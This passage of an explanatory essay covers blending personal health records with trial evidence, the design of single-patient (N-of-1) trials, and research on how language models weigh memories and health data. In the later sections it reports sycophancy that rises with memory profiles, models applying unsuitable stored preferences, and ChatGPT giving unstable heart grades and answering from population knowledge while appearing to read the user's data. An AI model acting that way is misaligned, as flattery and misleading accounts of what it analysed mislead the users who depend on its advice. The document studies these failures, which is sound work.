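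Letting experts try to improve on the rule did not help in the few settings where researchers had tested this. In an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people picked which of two baseball players had won an award, knowing that choosing the player from the higher-placed team would be right 70% of the time. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they followed the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by always following it.

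Most exceptions are less unusual than they look. Dawes once tested a cutoff for graduate school applications by secretly forwarding some that fell below it but showed a particular strength. His colleagues didn't rate any of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission, because applicants above the cutoff had comparable strengths. Similarly, a trial average already includes people with stressful jobs, bad nights and relatives who did badly on one of the drugs.

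Dawes and colleagues accept that experts sometimes have information that the formula lacks. They mention a study in which an intensive care doctor who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than a standard scoring system. But they recommend that people "use their heads to improve their models" by adding the missing information to the formula, where researchers can check whether it helps. They note that a later version of the scoring system outperformed such judgments.

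Donald Rubin tested shrinkage directly in a study of how 82 law schools could best combine college grades and admission test scores to predict students' results. Each school could use weights calculated from its own students in the previous year, average weights for all schools, or its own weights pulled partway toward the average. On new data, the third option generally predicted better than either of the others. The formula likewise pulls the estimate from the woman's log partway toward the population average.

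This evidence is mostly about predicting outcomes, such as who will reoffend, and not about which of two treatments suits someone better. Dawes and colleagues also acknowledge that few studies had tested whether experts could improve a rule's predictions. Still, the evidence supports a strict test for exceptions. A fact should override the average only if it would settle the question for nearly anyone, as a documented severe reaction to penicillin does. A weaker fact, such as the woman's use of naproxen, should change the population mean or v.

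The advisor should not make an exception for a surprising log, because the formula has already given it a weight. If the advisor raises that weight because −6 is so far from the trial average, it counts the same evidence twice.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

The decision depends on more than the estimated effect. *Evaluating Personalized (N-of-1) Trials in Rare Diseases* uses the simplest rule: the best treatment depends only on whether the person's individual effect is above or below zero. That is reasonable if the options are equally safe, cheap and pleasant. But suppose B would make the woman's ankles swell, and she would accept that only if B lowered her blood pressure by at least 3 mm Hg more than A. The estimated difference of −2 after four comparisons would then be too small, and she should stay on A.

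In other cases, a mistake costs about the same however large the difference between the options turns out to be. The advisor then needs the probability, p, that B is better. If wrongly choosing B is k times as costly as wrongly choosing A, the expected cost is k × (1 − p) for B and p for A. B is therefore the better choice only if

p > k / (k + 1)

If wrongly choosing A and wrongly choosing B are equally bad, the threshold for choosing B is a 50% chance that it is better. If wrongly choosing B is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%, which the 76% after four comparisons barely exceeds. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 80% and A is the better choice. If wrongly choosing A is twice as bad, the threshold falls to 33%. The 46% after one comparison would then justify B, although the estimate slightly favors A.

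A suspected penicillin allergy is an extreme case. If giving penicillin to someone with the allergy is 100 times as bad as needlessly choosing another antibiotic, a doctor should avoid it whenever the probability of an allergy is above about 1%. Even a vague memory of a childhood rash can therefore justify avoiding the drug.

Schmid and Yang report that some people will choose an option with a probability of being better just above 50%, while others need more certainty, and they recommend including the costs explicitly in the analysis. PRODUCE used a stricter rule, counting a child as a responder only if the chance of a meaningful improvement in pain (3 points) was above 50% and the chance of worsening was below 10%. If 3 mm Hg is the smallest difference that matters to the woman, her four comparisons give a 36% chance that B is better by at least that much and a 4% chance that A is. B would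 therefore fail the PRODUCE rule, despite its 76% chance of being at least slightly better.

Consumer apps that analyze health logs need thresholds too, because users want results within days. *Progressive Bayesian Confidence Architectures for Cold-Start Personal Health Analytics* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes three levels. A finding is a clue when the probability that its direction is correct exceeds 70%, and a pattern when that probability exceeds 85% and the estimate has stabilized. It becomes a correlation when the 95% interval excludes zero and the model's predictions pass a check. In simulated data, the system gave its first signals after about five days, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time, so it was overconfident even under ideal conditions.

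Whether a result meets thresholds like these also depends on the evidence used to calculate the probability. Chakraborty starts from a broad range of possible effects centered on zero, without using trial results. If an app analyzed the woman's first comparison without population evidence, it would find a 77% chance that B is better and report a clue in B's favor. Including the trial average lowers the chance to 46%, so the app would report nothing.

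## Running a trial on one person when the answer is unclear

Under the weighting formula, the woman's answer is A if people differ moderately in their response to these drugs and B if they differ a lot. She would learn more from an N-of-1 trial than from any further analysis of her old log. But the trial would take months of switching and measuring, so the advisor should first work out whether the result is likely to matter.

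### When a personal trial is worth the trouble

A personal trial makes most sense when the personal record and the population evidence favor different options, people plausibly differ in their response, and the result could change the choice. The advisor can check the last condition in advance. Suppose the woman made four more comparisons, free of bias and with the same σ of 10 mm Hg, and combined them with her log and the trial average of +4. The table shows the probability that her choice would change and how much this would lower her usual pressure on average.

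| τ (mm Hg) | Estimated advantage of A before the trial | Chance that the choice changes | Average gain (mm Hg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3.6 | almost 0% | 0.0 |
| 5 | +2.0 | 25% | 0.4 |
| 10 | −1.0 | 43% | 1.8 |

If τ is 2, the trial is pointless, because no likely result would outweigh the population evidence. PHYSIC suggested a τ between 6 and 11 for drugs like hers, which would make the average gain about 1 to 2 mm Hg. She may take the drug for decades, so that gain could justify seven or eight months of testing, but it wouldn't for a medicine she needed for only a few weeks. The trial may also require work from other people. *Conducting research in individual patients* lists matching placebos from a pharmacy, printed diaries, statistical analysis and the time spent instructing patients.

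Schmid and Yang list the conditions under which a personal trial is appropriate. Each of them rules out some common questions.

| Condition | Example that fails it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real doubt about which option is better | Insulin or no insulin in type 1 diabetes | The answer is known, and going without could kill |
| Effects that differ between people | Two brands of the same generic drug | The result would be almost entirely noise |
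| A stable, chronic condition | A cold | It clears up before the second period |
| Rapid onset | An antidepressant tested for one week | The drug has not started to work |
| No carryover | A memory technique for exams | The person can't unlearn it |
| An outcome that is easy to measure and returns to its starting level | Preventing strokes | One person can't have enough strokes to compare |

Measuring a different outcome sometimes makes a question testable in one person. *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* (Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid, 2026) discusses whether exercise improves someone's blood sugar. HbA1c, the usual blood test, reflects changes over about three months, so it suits an ordinary trial better. A continuous glucose monitor can show the effect on the same day, which makes a personal trial practical.

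Questions about work often meet these conditions. Someone who wonders whether they write more before or after lunch could toss a coin for each pair of working days to decide which day to write before lunch and which day to write after, and have ten comparisons within a month.

### Designing the trial

Before she starts, the woman and her doctor should decide which outcome they will use to compare the drugs and how large a difference would matter. She could use her average systolic pressure at home and keep 3 mm Hg as the smallest advantage that would make up for B's ankle swelling. If she chose the outcome afterwards, she would have several chances to find one that favored the drug she already liked.

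The trial should compare treatments she would be willing to continue. For her, those are A and B at full doses. The question of her naproxen should be settled before the trial starts, and her use of it should stay the same throughout. If she had five drugs to compare, a fixed schedule would take too long, and she might need an adaptive design, which changes the schedule in response to early results.

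Each period has to be long enough for the treatment to take full effect. PHYSIC used seven to nine weeks. Four weeks would be a reasonable compromise for her if she ignored the readings from the first two and measured twice a day in the last two. Ignoring the early readings also gives the previous drug time to wear off. Schmid and Yang call this an analytic washout. The alternative, a break without treatment, lengthens the trial and may be unsafe. PRODUCE, the set of diet trials in children, dropped the first weekly measurement from each eight-week period. The drawback of an analytic washout is that investigators have to assume how long the old treatment's effect lasts.

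She can toss a coin to decide the order within each pair of periods, giving a sequence such as AB, BA, BA, AB. She should do this for every pair before the trial begins, so that she can't switch early because of a bad week. To blind the trial, a pharmacist could put both drugs in identical capsules. If that costs too much, a monitor that stores readings without displaying them would at least prevent her from measuring again until she got a number she liked. Blinding matters more for pain or mood than for blood pressure, and it is impossible if one of the options is massage.

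The number of cycles, each with one period on each drug, depends on how certain she needs to be. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. To meet that standard for a difference of 4 mm Hg, she would need 49 cycles, or about seven and a half years. She can choose between two reasonable drugs with much less certainty. After four cycles, her average difference would have a standard error of 5 mm Hg, and the weighting formula can combine that average with the trial evidence. Taking more readings within a period can't replace switching more often, because weather, stress and illness vary from one period to the next.

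She also needs a stopping rule. Medical reasons to stop include fainting and swelling of the lips or tongue. ACE inhibitors can cause this swelling, which needs emergency care. Stopping as soon as one drug looks better is a mistake. Suppose the drugs were equally good and she tested for a difference at the 5% level after each of the four cycles. If she stopped at the first significant result, she would have about a 13% chance of wrongly concluding that one drug was better.

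Finally, she and the advisor should write down how they will analyze the data before seeing any of it. They could average the last two weeks of each period, subtract one drug's average from the other's within each pair, and combine the mean difference with the trial average. They also need a plan for missing readings. If low pressure on B makes her dizzy and she skips measurements on those days, B's average will look too high. Schmid and Yang therefore advise recording why data are missing.

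### Trend, autocorrelation and carryover

A trend is a change that would have happened on either drug. Suppose the woman's pressure drifts down by 2 mm Hg a month as summer approaches. In the order ABAB, B always comes a month after A, so B looks 2 mm Hg better than it is. In the order ABBA, the drift affects both drugs equally and cancels out. Tossing a coin to order each pair makes the error as likely to favor A as B, but with four pairs there is still a one-in-eight chance that all have the same order. She could avoid this by choosing at random among the six schedules that have two AB pairs and two BA pairs. In Schmid and Yang's model, the trend can be a straight line or, for conditions that come and go, a cycle.

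Autocorrelation, the resemblance between neighboring measurements, affects daily readings as well as the comparisons in a long log. If each day's reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, and the correlation halves with every further day, 14 daily readings estimate the average about as precisely as five independent ones. An analysis that treats all 14 as independent will make the result look too certain. The simplest remedy is to use one average per period, but an analyst can also estimate the correlation and adjust for it.

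The choice of model can decide the result. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) describes a study in which two researchers tested how sleep loss affected their own blood glucose. Each trial had eight three-day periods, some of which began with a night of no more than four hours' sleep. The target for all other nights was at least six hours. Only one researcher collected enough data. In the planned analysis, sleep loss raised glucose slightly (P = 0.02). After the researchers adjusted the model, other factors explained most of the variation and the effect was no longer detectable (P = 0.66). The second model may be better, but choosing a model after seeing both results allows researchers to pick the answer they prefer.

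Carryover usually makes the options look more alike than they are. Suppose a tablet lowers someone's pain by 3 points, and the effect halves every week after they stop. If they alternate weekly between the tablet and a placebo, an average of 72% of the effect remains during each placebo week, so the tablet seems to help by about 0.8 points. If they use four-week periods and count only the last week of each, 9% remains and the measured benefit is 2.7 points.

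### The PREEMPT trial

Even a well-designed personal trial is useful only if it improves decisions or health. The PREEMPT study tested whether personal trials do this by randomly assigning patients with chronic muscle or joint pain either to run an N-of-1 trial with a phone app or to receive their usual care.

*The PREEMPT study* (Barr, Marois and colleagues, 2015) describes the design. Each patient in the app group worked with a clinician to choose two treatments to compare, such as acetaminophen, an anti-inflammatory drug, a low-dose opioid, massage or a combination. They also chose treatment periods of one or two weeks and two to four cycles, for a total of 4 to 12 weeks. The app randomized the order of treatments, notified patients when to switch and collected daily reports of pain and side effects. It blocked clinicians from combining two products that both contained acetaminophen. Afterwards,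 the patient and clinician reviewed the results together.

*Effect of Mobile Device–Supported Single-Patient Multi-crossover Trials* (Kravitz, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported results for 215 patients in northern California. The main measure was pain interference, or how much pain disrupts daily life, on a scale from 41 to 78. After six months it had fallen in both groups, by 1.36 points more in the app group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.91 points more to 0.19 points less (P = 0.09). A small benefit is possible, but a large average benefit is unlikely. PRODUCE set the smallest meaningful change on its version of the scale at 3 points.

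Patients in the app group did report more shared decision-making about their medication, by 11.9 points, and 88% said the app could help people like them. They may also have needed fewer drugs. Odineal, Marois and colleagues found in *Effect of Mobile Device-Assisted N-of-1 Trial Participation on Analgesic Prescribing* (2020) that the odds of having a prescription for an anti-inflammatory drug fell by about half relative to usual care, with no increase in average pain. Opioid prescriptions did not change significantly, and the researchers describe the results as exploratory.

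One explanation for the weak main result is that neither option proved better in more than 75% of the personal trials, as McDonald, McGree and Bazzano pointed out in a 2019 letter to the journal. They also thought that one or two weeks might be too short for treatments like exercise, and 48% of patients had included something other than a drug. Kravitz and two co-investigators replied that they had tried to balance rigor with patients' convenience, and acknowledged that they hadn't tracked whether patients kept using the treatment that did better.

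A short trial works better when the effect is large. Another letter came from Smith, a doctor with a food-triggered inflammation of the esophagus and near-daily symptoms. Smith gave up all milk products for eight weeks, and the symptoms disappeared, then returned after a meal that included bread pudding with ice cream. The usual way to find the trigger can take up to five endoscopies. Smith's test was unblinded and had only one cycle, but a complete change in near-daily symptoms is much harder to attribute to chance than a difference of one or two points in pain. However, symptoms don't reliably show whether the inflammation has healed, so a patient should ask a doctor before skipping the endoscopies.

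### What patients did with their results

*Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials* (Kravitz, Marois and colleagues, 2021) compared the preferences of 87 PREEMPT patients before and after their personal trials, and found that 40% changed their minds. Of the 62 who started with a preference, 45 kept it, 9 came to prefer the other treatment and 8 became unsure. Of the 25 who started unsure, 18 ended with a preference.

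These changes did not always follow the results. Under the strictest rule, which required a probability above 97.5% that one treatment was better for pain, 24% of trials had a clear result. Under the loosest, which accepted any improvement in pain and in three of five other outcomes, 63% did. Under the strictest rule, three patients got a result that contradicted their initial preference, and none of them switched. Under every rule, at least 74% of patients with an unclear result still expressed a definite preference afterwards.

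Some of this was reasonable, since a patient with years of experience of a painkiller has no reason to abandon it because a six-week trial was inconclusive, and some patients may care more about constipation or drowsiness than about a small difference in pain. But depending on the rule, up to 30% of patients with a clear result preferred the treatment that had done worse.

The way patients saw their results may have contributed. Whitney, Ward and colleagues interviewed 33 participants for *Patient Perceptions of Their Own Data in mHealth Technology–Enabled N-of-1 Trials* (2018) and found that they valued daily tracking at least as much as the final comparison. Of the 30 who rated the graphs, 16 chose one of the two showing statistical uncertainty as the least helpful. One patient said the clinician "had no idea what the graphs meant". Another abandoned both treatments halfway through for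 his own "Plan C".

An AI advisor could give the result in a sentence, such as "B is probably better for you, but there is about a one-in-four chance that A is." It could also ask the woman before the trial what result would make her change drugs, and remind her of her answer afterwards.

### Whether personal trials improve health

PREEMPT is one of the larger trials in a small field. *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* (Samuel, Wootton and colleagues, 2022) found 12 studies that compared personal trials with usual care, eight of which had published results. Only one showed a benefit in its main outcome. In that study, parents of children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder were more willing to accept the drug methylphenidate after a personal trial. However, the study assigned children by clinic instead of at random, and had eight-week results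 for fewer than half of them.

The largest study, I-STOP-AFib, recruited 446 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Those in the personal-trial group tested a suspected trigger for three of six weeks. They later had fewer episodes than the comparison group, but this was a secondary outcome, and nearly 30% of participants dropped out. In a study of 51 people with osteoarthritis, personal trials seemed expensive, partly because the researchers counted the cost of extra visits only for the personal-trial group, although both groups had them.

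Most of these studies were too small to detect a modest benefit. Recruitment and retention remain difficult. A Swiss trial in chronic pain that the review listed as ongoing has since stopped, according to ISRCTN's *Can within-patient controlled trials help to personalize the treatment of chronic pain?* (2018). Even in PRODUCE, where patients helped design the schedule to keep children from dropping out, only 21 of 54 completed all four periods.

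An advisor therefore shouldn't promise that a personal trial will make someone healthier. The better reason to suggest one is that the person has a specific question it can answer.

### Letting a model decide when to experiment

In their paper on large AI models in health care, Konigorski and colleagues propose using personal trials to gather information about an individual that such models can't provide. A model trained on population data would rank the options and estimate its uncertainty. If the uncertainty was high, the system would start an N-of-1 trial on the person's device. It would then update its estimates using Bayes' rule, giving more weight to personal results as they accumulated. With the person's consent, it could also share anonymized results to improve the population estimates.

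They illustrate this with Alice, an invented patient who has 12 migraine days a month. The model estimates the probability that each of four options is best: 32% for regular sleep, 30% for magnesium, 23% for less caffeine and 15% for the drug propranolol. Options above 25% qualify for a trial, so Alice compares regular sleep, magnesium and a placebo in six two-week periods. The imagined result is a 90% probability that magnesium prevents at least two migraine days a month.

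A real trial of that size would rarely give such a clear answer. If each day independently had a 40% chance of migraine and each option were tried for two periods, the difference between the two options would have a standard error of about four days a month. Alice would need about seven fewer migraine days a month on magnesium than on placebo to reach 90% without the population evidence. Preventive treatments for migraine can also take longer than two weeks to work. The example shows how the parts of the system would fit together, but Alice would need longer periods and more of them.

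Some of those parts already exist. PREEMPT and I-STOP-AFib used apps that randomized the schedule, collected data and displayed results, and Schmid and Yang have released software for the analysis. Combining them with a large model is still a proposal, and Konigorski and colleagues report no test of it on patients. A test should compare the system with a simpler one that recommends the option with the best average, because PREEMPT showed that people can like a personal trial without clearly benefiting from it.

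### What an advisor should not suggest testing at home

Konigorski and colleagues propose sorting options by risk. People could test lifestyle changes and supplements in personal trials with informed consent, but common medications only with clinical oversight. For surgery or chemotherapy, the model could suggest hypotheses, but patients would not run personal trials. The system would also check for known dangers and stop a trial if symptoms passed a set threshold.

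An AI advisor should not suggest that someone stop a protective drug to see how they feel unless a clinician is involved. A person who stops taking a blood thinner for two weeks may notice fewer bruises and conclude that they are better off, but such a short trial would almost certainly not show the higher risk of stroke. SAMSON included months without statins, but under medical supervision. Suddenly stopping a beta-blocker, a steroid or an opioid can also cause withdrawal effects, which are sometimes dangerous and can be mistaken for proof that the person needed the drug.

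Even a lifestyle change can be unsafe for a particular person. A salt substitute that contains potassium could raise potassium to a dangerous level in someone who takes an ACE inhibitor and naproxen. Sleeping four hours a night is unsafe for anyone who has to drive the next day. PREEMPT excluded people who were pregnant, had bipolar disorder or misused alcohol or prescription drugs, and each participant's own clinician confirmed that they were suitable. An AI advisor in a chat window has only the information the user has provided or connected, so it should ask about other medicines and conditions before suggesting even a mild experiment.

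The woman should therefore not start alternating A and B on her own. The advisor can draft the schedule, the stopping rule and the analysis for her to take to her doctor. The doctor would need to prescribe both drugs and check her kidney function and potassium, especially if she keeps taking naproxen.

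## How language models use personal histories

An advisor that followed the weighting formula would change its recommendation much more after eight careful comparisons than after one. Language models don't apply that formula unless asked, and instead answer from the text they have. Researchers have begun to measure how much the evidence in that text influences the answer, mostly with tasks that are simpler than medical advice but have a known right answer.

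### Measuring the weight of a belief

The most precise measurements come from coin tosses. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates what a model predicts from how much new evidence changes that prediction. Suppose two people start with no idea whether a coin is fair. One sees one head in two tosses and the other sees 20 heads in 40, so both should now give heads a 50% chance. If the next toss is heads, the first person should move to 60% and the second only to 51%. The difference in their evidence becomes visible only after that new toss.

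Li and colleagues therefore gave models some evidence about a coin, added new tosses (usually 16, with 25% or 75% heads) and asked for an estimate. After doing this with many starting shares of heads, they fitted a line:

new estimate = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads)

Here a shows how much the old evidence still influences the estimate, S shows how much the new tosses influence it, and c is a constant. If there are m new tosses, the old belief is worth

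W = m × a / S

tosses. (The capital W distinguishes this from the personal weight w.) For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so W is 64, as it should be. The extra 2 in the denominator comes from starting with every possible bias equally likely.

The models received the evidence in several forms. A record listed all 64 outcomes in order, while a summary gave only the number of heads and tails. The order of tosses carries no information about a coin's bias, so the models should give both forms the weight of 64 tosses.

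### The same evidence in two forms

Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Across these models, 64 tosses were worth 20 to 53 as a record and 9 to 151 as a summary. The wording of the question mattered too, as the results for four of the models show:

| Model | Record, "how many heads in 100 tosses?" | Summary, same question | Record, "chance that the next toss is heads?" | Summary, same question |
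|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

All the records received too little weight, whereas summaries could receive too little or too much. For example, suppose half of the 64 tosses were heads and 12 of the next 16 are heads. The right estimate is then 55%. A model that treated the first 64 tosses as 9 would estimate 65%, and one that treated them as 151 would estimate 52%.

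Larger models did no better. The weights in the three largest were wrong by a factor of 2.5 on average, compared with 2.1 in the other six. The smallest models hardly used the stated number of tosses. When a summary's count rose eightfold, from 8 to 64, its weight under the first question changed by a factor of only 0.7 to 3.5.

Li and colleagues propose that these models carry forward an answer without the evidence behind it, and have to work out its weight again each time they reread the text. That would explain why the form of the text matters so much. It also fits the results from three of the Qwen models when they reasoned before answering. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated from the total, and the 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 tosses in either form. If a model miscounted, it carried the mistake into its answer.

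Li and colleagues also tested three commercial models. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the corresponding record. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64. Opus has a reasoning step that users can't switch off, and readers can't tell from the replies alone whether a model did the counting before it answered. Even so, the result shows that a current model can correctly give a summary about the same weight as the corresponding record.

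### What this means for memory

Li and colleagues conclude that a language model doesn't update on a memory summary as it would on the record the summary replaces. It can update too much or too little, so developers can't correct the error by multiplying every weight by the same number.

An error of this size could reverse the choice between A and B in the closer case, where the trials favor A by 2 mm Hg. Eight comparisons averaging −6 give an estimate of −3.3, which strongly favors B. If a model underweighted them as much as the 397B model underweighted its summary, they would count as about one comparison, and the estimate would slightly favor A. If a model instead overweighted a single comparison by the largest factor in the study, the estimate would move from +0.4 to −1.0, favoring B on very little evidence.

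Writing out the counts can't help if the memory holds only her opinion that B works better. A more useful memory would read:

> Her home blood pressure averaged 138 on drug A (one month, late winter) and 132 on drug B (one month, spring). She switched once, in a known order, and knew which drug she was taking.

Even this helps only if the model calculates with it. An advisor should therefore write down the number of comparisons, its assumptions about τ and σ, and the resulting weight before making a recommendation. A user can ask for these steps and could then spot a miscount.

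Coin tosses are simpler evidence than a person's health history, though, because every toss is equally reliable and neither expectations nor the weather affect the result. The experiment also involved weighing old and new evidence about the same coin, whereas an advisor has to weigh one person's results against findings about other people. A model that handled 64 tosses perfectly might still give a diary recording one change of treatment as much weight as a blinded trial.

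A little evidence suggests that language models can learn something like shrinkage. In *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, Kapatsinski (2026) trained GPT-2, a small early model, on an artificial language in which some words appeared in many contexts and others in few. The model's predictions for rare contexts moved toward the average for similar contexts, and moved further when those contexts behaved alike, as they would under the shrinkage formula. But the match was best after about 11 passes through the training data, and by the fortieth the frequency of a context no longer had a significant effect. The study also concerns patterns learned in training, whereas a user's log appears in the prompt.

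### Deferring to the user

A model can also give a user's history too much influence by agreeing with the user. Researchers call this sycophancy, and memory may make it worse because a system that knows the user's opinions and self-image has more to agree with.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 38 American college students to use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then had five models give personal advice with the raw conversations, with a condensed description of the user called a memory profile, and with neither. Another model judged whether each reply acknowledged any wrongdoing by the person asking.

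Adding a memory profile increased overly agreeable replies by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout, but the raw conversations raised agreement by 25%. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either. Invented conversations that had nothing to do with the user also raised agreement, by 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a long context alone seems to make some models more agreeable.

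These were mostly questions about who was in the wrong, and taking the user's side in a quarrel is different from overrating a blood pressure log. But the woman's opinion that B suits her would probably be in her memory profile, and agreeing with it would be the easy answer.

Even accurate memories can make a model's answers worse, so removing false ones wouldn't solve the problem. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) selected test questions for which the stored memories were both accurate and relevant. Adding these memories cut accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Of the answers that had been correct without memories, 19.4% became wrong, all in the direction the memory suggested. The test may have had only 75 questions, 25 from each of three benchmarks, since that size would fit all the published percentages. In that case, 14 of 72 correct answers became wrong.

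In one example from Ning and colleagues, a memory records that the user is a cardiologist. If the user asks about a new treatment guideline, the model can reasonably use technical language and skip the basics. But suppose the cardiologist prefers treatment A for a patient whose own test results support treatment B. The memory is accurate and relevant to how the model should explain its answer, but it isn't evidence about this patient. Ning and colleagues propose that the model work out, before answering, which conclusions each memory can and can't support.

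### Preferences and records of outcomes

Most tests of language models' memory concern preferences, such as whether a user likes jokes or bold text. An advisor can use preferences to learn what someone wants, and a record of outcomes as evidence of what works for them. An assistant may store both in the same list, along with facts and opinions that should affect its answer in other ways.

| What the memory says about the woman | What it should affect |
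|---|---|
| She likes short answers | The style of the reply |
| She would accept swollen ankles only for a further fall of 3 mm Hg | How large B's advantage must be |
| She works as a nurse | How technical the explanation is |
| She thinks B suits her better | Which questions the advisor asks about her evidence |
| She averaged 138 on A and 132 on B, with one switch | The estimate of A's advantage for her |

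The second row is a preference that should affect the choice of drug, so an advisor can't ignore preferences in medical questions. The fourth row is the most likely to cause trouble, because it sounds like a result but contains no data.

Models often apply a user's preferences in situations they don't suit. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with the stored profiles of ten invented users, each containing about 152 facts and preferences. The models wrote messages for 39 formal situations, such as explaining a tax discrepancy to a government agent. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each situation. GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the unsuitable preferences, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 53% and Gemini 3 Pro 86%. Some messages opened a loan application with a joke or filled a note to a financial advisor with emojis.

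The small Mistral 7B had the lowest rate of applying unsuitable preferences, 38%, but it also applied only half of the suitable ones. Turning on reasoning made the two model families compared apply more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable. A plain instruction to use only suitable preferences worked better, cutting Gemini 3 Pro's error rate from 86% to 13% and GPT-5.2's from 41% to 22%. Both models still applied at least 85% of the suitable preferences.

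A model can fail in this way even when it recognizes that a preference doesn't fit. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) reused the BenchPreS cases and asked models only to label each preference as suitable or not. Gemma-4-31B labeled 99% of the unsuitable preferences correctly. When the researchers asked it to write the message, another model scored the leakage of those same preferences at 9.44 out of 10.

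To find out why, Jang and colleagues asked models to label the preferences before writing the message. The labels often got worse. For example, Ministral-3-8B's accuracy on unsuitable preferences fell from 84% to 19%. Announcing that an answer would follow was enough to shift models toward applying a preference, although they could still rank suitable preferences above unsuitable ones about as well as before. Subtracting a constant from the models' scores removed part of the problem, as did the extra labeling step. In Gemma, the labeling step cut the leakage score to 1.83, but the model then also rejected more of the preferences it should have used.

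This suggests that an AI advisor should decide whether a remembered fact is relevant to the choice in a separate step, before being asked to write the answer. However, none of these studies tested this with a record of outcomes, and the models Jang and colleagues tested have at most 31 billion parameters.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in everyday requests. In the paper's example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep, and the assistant recommends fast tracks. When the right response was to ignore a stored preference, people recognized this 86% of the time. GPT-5 did so 12% of the time, GPT-4.1 28% and DeepSeek-V3 38%, even though the prompt included an instruction to check whether the preference applied. Feng and colleagues argue that more capable models do worse. That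 is hard to conclude from four models, particularly since the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest (6%).

### Apple Watch data and a grade from F to B

In January 2026, Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler connected ChatGPT Health to ten years of data from his Apple Watch, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. When he asked for a simple score for his heart health, ChatGPT gave him an F. After he added his medical records, it gave him a D. When he later repeated the question several times, the grades ranged from F to B. His doctor said his risk of a heart attack was so low that insurance probably wouldn't pay for a further fitness test. The column also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*.

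Fowler gave the same data to Anthropic's Claude, which had just gained a similar feature. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT, Claude Clash With Doctors Over Apple Health Data* notes that he had joined limited-access programs for both products. Claude first gave him a C, then grades ranging from a C to a B− on later tries.

Several errors contributed to the low grades:

- ChatGPT relied heavily on VO2 max, the most oxygen a person can use during exercise. The watch only estimates it, and independent researchers have found that the estimates average 13% too low. Someone with a true value of 40 would see about 35. Claude gave this one measure a D+.
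- It also emphasized heart-rate variability, which the cardiologist Eric Topol told Fowler was too imprecise to be the main basis for a grade.
- Fowler's resting heart rate changed sharply whenever he got a new watch. ChatGPT treated these changes as signs of a change in his health.
- Across conversations, ChatGPT lost track of his age and sex, and sometimes left recent blood tests out of its analysis.

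ChatGPT had access to his blood pressure and cholesterol, which large studies have linked to heart disease, but it based much of its judgment on the watch's estimates.

The changing grades are a separate problem, because a user who asks once can't tell that the next answer might be two grades higher. Asking several times would reveal this, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Claude's grades varied less, but it too relied on the VO2 max estimate more than Fowler thought it should.

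This is one man's experience with an early version, and it can't show how often such errors occur. A letter grade for heart health has no agreed definition, and Fowler's request for a simple score encouraged a blunt reply. But ChatGPT refused to estimate the age at which he would die, so it could have refused to give a grade too. OpenAI told him that it couldn't reproduce the large swings and that ChatGPT might weigh data sources slightly differently between conversations. The company said it was working on more stable answers before a wider release. Anthropic replied that some variation is inherent in chatbots.

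### Controlled tests of health data

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a controlled study, published in February 2026, of whether ChatGPT Health sends people to emergency care when they need it. The study's 60 written cases produced 960 conversations, and the tool underrated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies, according to Medical Economics. The researchers varied the context of each case but did not test how the tool weighs a long personal record. The study also predates the July launch.

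Two studies from September 2026 are more relevant, although neither tested ChatGPT through a connected account. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,084 multiple-choice questions about the records of 200 real people, which include blood tests and up to 500 days of wearable data per person. Each question has ten options, so guessing would score 10%. The 14 models tested scored from 19.6% (Llama-3.2-3B) to 72.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). All except Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at interpreting health findings than at working out what the data showed.

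Lee and colleagues compared two sets of questions to separate reading a person's data from relying on general knowledge. The questions were about how strongly two measurements moved together in one user. A model could guess the answer for steps and calories burned, because they are linked in nearly everyone, but it had to look at the data for resting heart rate and stress. The researchers matched the two sets so that the links were equally strong.

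| Model | Correct when general knowledge was enough | Correct when the model had to read the data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 94% |

GPT-5.4 did little better than guessing on the second set. There were few questions of this kind, so most of the figures in the last column could be off by more than ten points, but that can't explain a 48-point gap. GPT-5.4's results resemble those of an advisor who gives the population answer while appearing to have consulted the log. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 hardly showed this pattern.

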